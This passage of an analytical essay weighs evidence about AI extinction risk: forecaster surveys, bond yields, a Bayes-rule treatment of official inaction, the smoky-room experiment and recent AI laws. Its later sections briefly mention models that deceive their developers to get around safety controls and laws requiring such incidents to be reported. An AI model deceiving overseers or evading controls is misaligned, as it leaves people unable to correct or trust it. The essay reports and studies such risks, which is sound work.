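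Grace's reply addresses the wording but not accuracy, since thousands of people can give similar answers to four questions and still be wrong. The researchers also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in 2024 gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. With estimates this far apart, at least some of these researchers must be badly wrong.

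People can think extinction is a real possibility without it being their main concern. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their primary worry when they could answer freely. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

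One way to choose between long-range forecasts is to trust whoever has the best record on shorter-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The specialists' forecasts of AI benchmarks later proved more accurate. This counts somewhat in favour of the higher estimate, because someone who expects slow progress has less reason to fear powerful AI this century.

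Accuracy on short-term AI forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. When the institute compared individual participants, those with more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. Predicting a benchmark score mostly requires knowing how quickly AI is improving, while predicting extinction also requires knowing whether people will keep control of very capable systems, what those systems would do otherwise, and how governments will react. Forecasters can be right about a machine's abilities and wrong about the consequences, as they were with cars and radiologists.

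Nobody can build up a track record on extinction itself, either, and it would take an enormous one to tell a 3% chance from the superforecasters' 0.38%. If a hundred separate technologies each had a 3% chance of causing a disaster, the probability that none of them did would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a 0.38% chance each, it would be about 68%. A hundred safe technologies in a row would therefore favour the superforecasters' number by only about 14 to one. AI is a single case, and its outcome is not yet known.

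In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because it needs rules that people with different opinions can share. She strongly disagrees with sceptics about the danger of AI, but has some sympathy with their complaint that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. She also points out that science's standard of evidence can make it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

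Researchers will at least be able to check forecasts of smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster was more worried here, at 70%. Fifty deaths is far below extinction, however, so a correct forecast would show little about the larger risk.

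A panel of 272 experts made predictions that can be checked sooner. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of them. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts had to choose three main concerns, no more than 26.8% of them chose any one risk, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

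In 2030, people should be able to count deaths and estimate losses, though they may disagree about how much AI contributed. It will be harder to agree on whether democracy has suffered civilisation-scale damage. Some of the most alarming recent warnings are even vaguer, including one that gives a clear deadline but no clear probability. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

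## Does official inaction show that a danger is not serious?

Forecasters disagree so much about the chance of an AI catastrophe that what governments are doing might seem a better guide to the danger. Officials have advisers, money and a duty to protect people, so if they aren't treating a technology as an emergency, they may know that it isn't one.

### The case for trusting official calm

Critics often underrate the argument that a danger is probably not serious if governments have not acted on it. No single scientist knows everything relevant to a technology's risks, but a government can ask engineers, economists and spies, and compare their answers. It can also see things the public can't. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests some leading models before companies release them. So someone outside government who is more worried than officials may know less than they do.

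Governments also prepare for some dangers that are very unlikely. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, although no such asteroid has struck in recorded history. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, more than twenty years after smallpox had died out. It is therefore fair to ask why officials would search for asteroids but neglect something much more likely to kill everyone.

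When a government can keep secrets, its apparent inaction is harder to interpret because it may be hiding its precautions, as the United States did while it was building the atomic bomb.

Officials may also be calm because they don't expect the technology to work. Governments license SpaceX's rockets without planning for the city it wants to build on Mars, and we can't infer from this whether such a city would be dangerous. Something similar may have happened with AI. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites an adviser who said in June 2025 that most of Congress did not seem to believe AI companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. If so, Congress was calm mainly because it doubted the technology would arrive, and politicians have no special skill at forecasting technology.

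### What interest rates imply

Investors' behavior is a better guide than politicians' to whether a danger is serious in one respect, because investors can get rich by being right when everyone else is wrong. In early 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon. They developed the argument that November in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

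Their evidence is the real interest rate, which is the interest on a loan after allowing for inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, and also if they expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If investors were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%.

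Actual rates were much lower. The US government's 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they estimated, investors could easily make $1 trillion in the market for US government bonds alone.

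Chow and colleagues also checked whether people behave as the theory predicts. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth. The evidence on how people respond to the prospect of death is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to a risk of human extinction.

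Low interest rates are good evidence that investors were not confident of an imminent transformation, but much weaker evidence against a smaller risk. Suppose investors thought there was a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that savings no longer mattered. A 20-year bond would then have a 10% chance of being useless to its owner, so it should be worth about 10% less. That discount adds only about half a percentage point to the bond's annual interest rate. A 50% chance would add about 3.5 points.

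A change of half a point would be hard to notice, because the American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and rose by more than 1.6 points over the next nine months for reasons that had little to do with AI. Investors could have taken a 10% risk of extinction entirely seriously without visibly affecting the bond market.

### Why bond prices are hard to read

People who expect a disaster may still save. A couple who think there is an even chance that AI will kill everyone before they retire will still need a pension if it doesn't, and they will be poor if they have already spent everything.

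The link between growth and interest rates is also more complicated than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI will let people buy ten times as much of what they already have, they may feel less need to save. But if it will bring new goods, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life, they might save more to afford them.

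Interest rates could even fall if AI speeds up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans drops to nearly zero, and the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen, for example, if the gains go to shareholders while everyone else fears for their wages and buys safe bonds.

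Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so if a small elite expected to become very rich, its reluctance to save would still raise interest rates. Economists haven't settled which effect is larger. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca himself had used a different model and found that expecting such AI would raise interest rates substantially.

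In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), the economists Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on American government bonds moved around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

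This counts against the view that low rates show indifference to AI. Investors seem to respond to AI news, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues would expect. On the simplest model, the average release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations like Maresca's, and one in which AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. They say they can't tell from their data which of these is right.

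Other news could have moved yields on the same dates, and 30 releases is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi found that the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases. However, the economist Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell when companies kept a model's internal parameters private, but rose when they published them.

A more basic problem with judging danger from bond prices is that extinction and limitless wealth have the same effect on them, because savings lose their value in both. Andrews and Farboodi explained this in an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). Even if interest rates rose sharply, we couldn't tell from bond prices whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

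### Testing the argument with Bayes' rule

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much official inaction should change our estimate of a danger. Suppose people have warned about 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are seriously dangerous. If we know nothing else about one of them, the probability that it is seriously dangerous is 10%.

Suppose that institutions take no action on 70% of the serious dangers and on 95% of the harmless technologies. They will then leave alone 70 dangerous technologies and 855 harmless ones. If all we learn about a technology is that nobody is acting on it, the probability that it is dangerous becomes

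70 / (70 + 855) ≈ 7.6%.

Inaction by institutions this unreliable is barely reassuring. If they missed only 20% of serious dangers, they would leave alone 20 dangerous technologies and the same 855 harmless ones, and the probability that a technology they left alone is dangerous would fall to about 2.3%.

By the same calculation, institutions that miss 70% of serious dangers act on 30 dangerous technologies and 45 harmless ones, so when they act, the probability that the technology is dangerous rises to 40%.

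| Share of serious dangers that institutions miss | Probability of danger if they do nothing | Probability of danger if they act |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |

Official action changes the estimate much more than inaction does because action is rarer. Institutions that miss most dangers act on only 75 of the 1,000 technologies, so we should expect inaction in most cases.

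The starting estimate also matters a lot. Someone who thought a technology had a 50% chance of being dangerous would still put the chance at 42% after learning that unreliable institutions were doing nothing. People who disagree strongly about AI will therefore still disagree, even if they accept the same figures for how governments behave.

Official inaction is also easy to count twice as evidence. In 2024 the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. Those researchers presumably knew that governments were doing little about the risk, and may have allowed for this in their answers. Lowering their 10% because governments are inactive could then repeat an adjustment they had already made.

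### Which numbers does history support?

To use the calculation properly, we would need to know what share of serious dangers institutions had failed to act on at a comparable stage. The stage matters because nearly every institution looks negligent in the first year, but many act eventually. Of the five real dangers discussed earlier (asbestos, leaded petrol, BSE, CFCs and climate change), governments had failed to act on three five years after the warning, having restricted only CFCs and the sources of BSE. After 35 years, only leaded petrol was still unrestricted.

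The miss rate for these five cases is therefore 60% or 20%, depending on when we look. Those figures are close to the two rates in the calculation mostly by luck. Even if the five cases were a random sample of dangers, the true five-year rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They are also far from a random sample. People remember them because they were serious and, in most cases, because governments were slow to act.

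The answer also depends on what counts as action. If the Surgeon General's committee on leaded petrol counts, the US government acted almost immediately, but it then took no effective action for nearly fifty years.

We know even less about how often institutions act on unfounded warnings. Hansen and Tickner identified four needless regulations, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody has counted the unfounded warnings that regulators ignored. This gap matters little for judging inaction. If institutions acted on 20% of harmless technologies instead of 5%, and still missed 70% of the dangerous ones, the probability of danger after inaction would be 8.9% instead of 7.6%. The probability after action would fall much further, from 40% to 14%, so a government's decision to regulate AI would be weaker evidence of danger if it often regulated harmless technologies too.

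The history therefore supports treating early inaction as weak evidence of safety, but it can't show whether that inaction should lower a 10% risk estimate to 8% or to 4%.

Inaction by many governments may be little stronger as evidence than inaction by one, because governments read the same reports, consult the same experts and watch one another. If ten governments had each judged a danger independently, and each missed 70% of serious dangers, their combined inaction would lower the estimated chance that it is serious from 10% to about 0.5%. But if nine of them are calm because the tenth is calm, the nine add hardly any evidence.

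### People in a smoky room

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when each person in a group takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat in a small room filling out a questionnaire. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

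In an experiment by Latané and Darley, 18 of 24 students (75%) who were alone when smoke entered the room reported it within six minutes. Only one of ten did so when sitting with two actors who had been told to ignore it. In eight groups of three ordinary students, someone reported the smoke in only three groups. If each of those students had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone should have reported it in about 98% of groups.

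Some of the students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley thought that seeing others stay calm had led people to think the smoke was harmless. The students may also have been afraid of looking foolish, but we can't tell from their explanations how much each influence mattered.

Yudkowsky used the experiment in his 2017 essay about fire alarms. He thinks people in this situation are mainly afraid of embarrassment and mistake that fear for doubt about whether there is a fire. A fire alarm usually goes off when there is no fire, but it still helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes leaving socially acceptable.

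He argued that there would never be such an alarm for AI. When a computer became world chess champion, researchers learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. The same is true of almost any achievement, so people will always have a respectable reason not to act. If they waited for a sign that everyone accepted, they would wait until it was too late.

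Yudkowsky also had some evidence that experts' calm was not well founded. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested scoring 80–90% on a test in which a computer must work out what a pronoun refers to. We have only Yudkowsky's account of this, and researchers can know that AGI is far off without being able to predict the next two years. Still, an outsider who heard only the panel's agreement would have thought the experts were surer than they were. The 2009 panel of AI researchers left a similar impression, because its public summary gave little sign of its members' disagreements.

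### Do people really need an alarm?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepted much of this but disagreed about alarms, pointing out that people often ignore fire alarms (Grace, 2021). In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died when a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979. All of them were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

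Grace thinks that when alarms work, they do so for more ordinary reasons. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise. A nervous person can also cite the alarm, and not only his own judgement, as a reason to leave. In schools and offices, alarms are also a sign that someone in authority wants people to leave, and an official who wrote the evacuation rules years earlier could do so without looking frightened in front of anyone.

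She argues that people usually become concerned about a danger gradually. In a possible fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and a third remembers the dry grass in the next room. Concern about CFCs and recombinant DNA grew in roughly this way. Someone had to risk embarrassment by speaking early, but concern could spread without an event that convinced everyone at once.

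Grace still thinks that fear of embarrassment makes groups less cautious than they should be, but she describes the effect as a delay, not the near-paralysis that Yudkowsky described. According to a summary of her essay *Beyond fire alarms* on LessWrong, she suspects that something broader than embarrassment is involved, though many of her alternative explanations also imply that people take fewer precautions when others are watching.

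The history of other technologies fits Grace's view better, since governments eventually acted on most of the dangers described earlier. The smoke experiment lasted six minutes and involved strangers who could not go away and investigate, whereas civil servants have years, and some are employed to look for dangers. But a delay can be as bad as paralysis if the danger arrives quickly. The lesson for AI therefore depends on how much time there is, and neither the experiment nor the history shows that.

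If embarrassment made institutions half as likely to act, whether or not the danger was real, they would act on only 15% of serious dangers and 2.5% of harmless technologies. Inaction would then be even less reassuring, lowering the estimated probability of serious danger only from 10% to 8.8%. Action would still raise it to 40%, because institutions would remain six times as likely to act on a serious danger as on a harmless technology.

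Grace concluded that since people built fire alarms, they could build something similar for AI, for instance by agreeing in advance what they will do if a model passes a certain test. Governments could do this, and people who were not yet under pressure to look calm would then set the rules.

### AI as a live test

Pluralistic ignorance is a weaker explanation of official calm about AI than it was in 2017. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The absence of such a joint statement had reassured Dylan Matthews in 2015. An official who worried about extinction could now cite some of the most respected people in the field.

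Governments did respond. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful AI models, explicitly including models that might evade human control through deception. A few days later, 28 countries and the European Union attended a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain announced the institute that now tests models.

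Soon afterwards Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, argued that people who worried about AI had been wrong to assume that everyone else would ignore the problem. He noted that all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. He expected progress to remain visible over several years, and regulation to become stricter as AI became more capable.

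Barnett contrasted this with a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2011, in which a small team makes a breakthrough in a basement and its program soon improves itself beyond anyone's control. In that scenario, governments would have had nothing to regulate until it was too late. Barnett was right on this point, because by 2023 leading AI companies were famous and their models had millions of users.

Barnett also put a 60–90% probability on the United States adopting AI safety rules before 2035 that include sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He was more worried about clumsy laws than about no laws. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was legal.

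Yudkowsky and Soares reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. They wrote on their book's website that, as of August 2025, governments had not produced "anything approaching a serious response". They often met policymakers in Washington who thought the companies had AI under control, and people in the industry who thought regulation would solve the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that humanity would be more likely to rally against it as it rose.

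If that is common, people on both sides may believe in the danger but do little because they expect the other side to deal with it. The students in the smoky room, by contrast, doubted that there was a fire. Yudkowsky and Soares were describing their own meetings, though, and the officials whom campaigners meet may not be typical.

Events in 2025 gave them some support. Barnett had expected regulation to tighten as AI became more capable, but the federal government loosened it even though AI had advanced greatly since 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and in February his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

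Other governments continued to make rules. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which took effect the following January. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. In September 2026 the White House returned to the subject with a voluntary accord that, according to the Associated Press, commits leading technology companies to police themselves.

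### Do the new rules address loss of control?

A government can regulate AI heavily without doing anything about loss of control. For example, it might require labels on faked videos or forbid companies from using AI to reject job applicants unfairly. The measures below go further.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Report safety tests of the most powerful models | Covered models that could evade control; revoked in 2025 |
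| EU rules, enforceable from 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | The accompanying code of practice names it as one of four main risks |
| California's SB 53, in force from 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Names it as a catastrophic risk, but relies mostly on disclosure |
| White House accord, 2026 | Adopt internal controls and accept outside auditors | Could help if auditors examine it, but has no legal force |

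The European rules are the strongest of these. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can restrict it or order a company to withdraw it from the market. But the law largely exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and people could lose control of a model during that period. The code of practice partly fills the gap by asking companies to assess risks throughout development, but signing is voluntary and Meta refused.

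California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from such use. They must also report cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this significantly increases the risk of catastrophe. These reports are useful because officials can't respond to incidents they never hear about. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

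None of these laws requires a company to show that it can keep control of a more capable model before building one. Lawmakers may have had good reason to leave this out, since researchers don't agree on how anyone would show it. Still, requiring a safety plan does not ensure that the plan would work.

Barnett was right that governments would not ignore AI and that some would take loss of control seriously enough to name it in law. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that no government has done enough to prevent loss of control. They disagree partly because "serious response" has no agreed meaning. Barnett's forecast about deception will be a better test. The state laws don't settle that forecast, because they require companies to report certain kinds of deception but don't set standards for how to look for it.

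### When governments act for other reasons

If institutions rarely act on imaginary dangers, the new laws should raise our estimate of how dangerous AI is, but only if officials acted because of the danger.

Some of the most forceful government action on AI has had little to do with loss of control. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's development of weapons and surveillance. The restrictions are evidence that American officials expected AI to be powerful, but the officials would have had the same reason to act if AI were easy to control. Suppose that, because of rivalry with another country, a government has a 50% chance of acting if loss of control is a serious danger and a 45% chance if it isn't. Seeing the government act should then raise a 10% estimate that the danger is serious to only about 11%.

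Rivalry may even increase the danger if it encourages companies to release models they don't yet understand. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that politicians who talk about winning the race implicitly assume that someone will solve the technical problems, since otherwise nobody can win. They add that some politicians may only be thinking of better chatbots.

Lobbying makes both official action and inaction harder to interpret. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He reasonably objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. But a governor who wanted to keep an important industry happy might have vetoed it however dangerous the models were,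 so we can infer little about the danger from the veto.

Companies can also lobby for regulation out of self-interest, because large firms can afford paperwork that might ruin a small competitor. Sceptics could see Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 this way. That motive is hard to rule out, but the law's strictest requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to protect large companies from small ones.

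Action is better evidence when the people taking it give up something valuable and have no other obvious reason to act. For example, when geneticists paused their own experiments in 1974, this was strong evidence that they were worried, even though the danger may have been much smaller than they feared.

### When is inaction reassuring?

Official inaction should reassure us in many situations. If a city's water company tests the supply every day and has not told people to boil their water, a resident can safely drink from the tap. Bacteria in water are a familiar hazard, and the company knows which tests will detect them. It is also responsible for the result, and a warning does little harm compared with an outbreak. Each of these makes the company less likely to do nothing if the water is unsafe.

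The same conditions help explain why NASA looks for asteroids. Craters show that impacts happen, and in July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet crash into Jupiter. Congress asked NASA to search, so one agency was responsible. At first the search cost only a few million dollars a year, and no industry lost money because of it. If NASA says it knows of no large asteroid on course to hit Earth in the next century, we have good reason to relax.

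Leaded petrol met fewer of the conditions. Lead was a familiar poison, and a ban in 1925 would still have cost little. But the Surgeon General had no power to impose one, and the most widespread harm was almost impossible to detect in any individual child. A driver who took the government's inaction as a sign of safety would have been wrong for decades.

Loss of control of AI meets hardly any of the conditions that tend to prompt officials to act. Nobody has experience of a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. Responsibility is divided between companies, US state governments, the US federal government and the European Union, and each can hope that another will deal with the problem. There is some visible evidence, such as models that deceive their developers in tests, but experts disagree about whether this is an early sign of something much worse or a fault that companies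 will fix.

The biggest obstacle to government action may be that it can put a country at a disadvantage to its rivals. NASA could search for asteroids without worrying that China would gain an advantage by not searching. A government that restricts its own AI companies may lose investment, tax revenue and military power to a country that doesn't. Even officials who privately believed there was a 10% chance of catastrophe might therefore do little if they expected a rival to build the same systems anyway.
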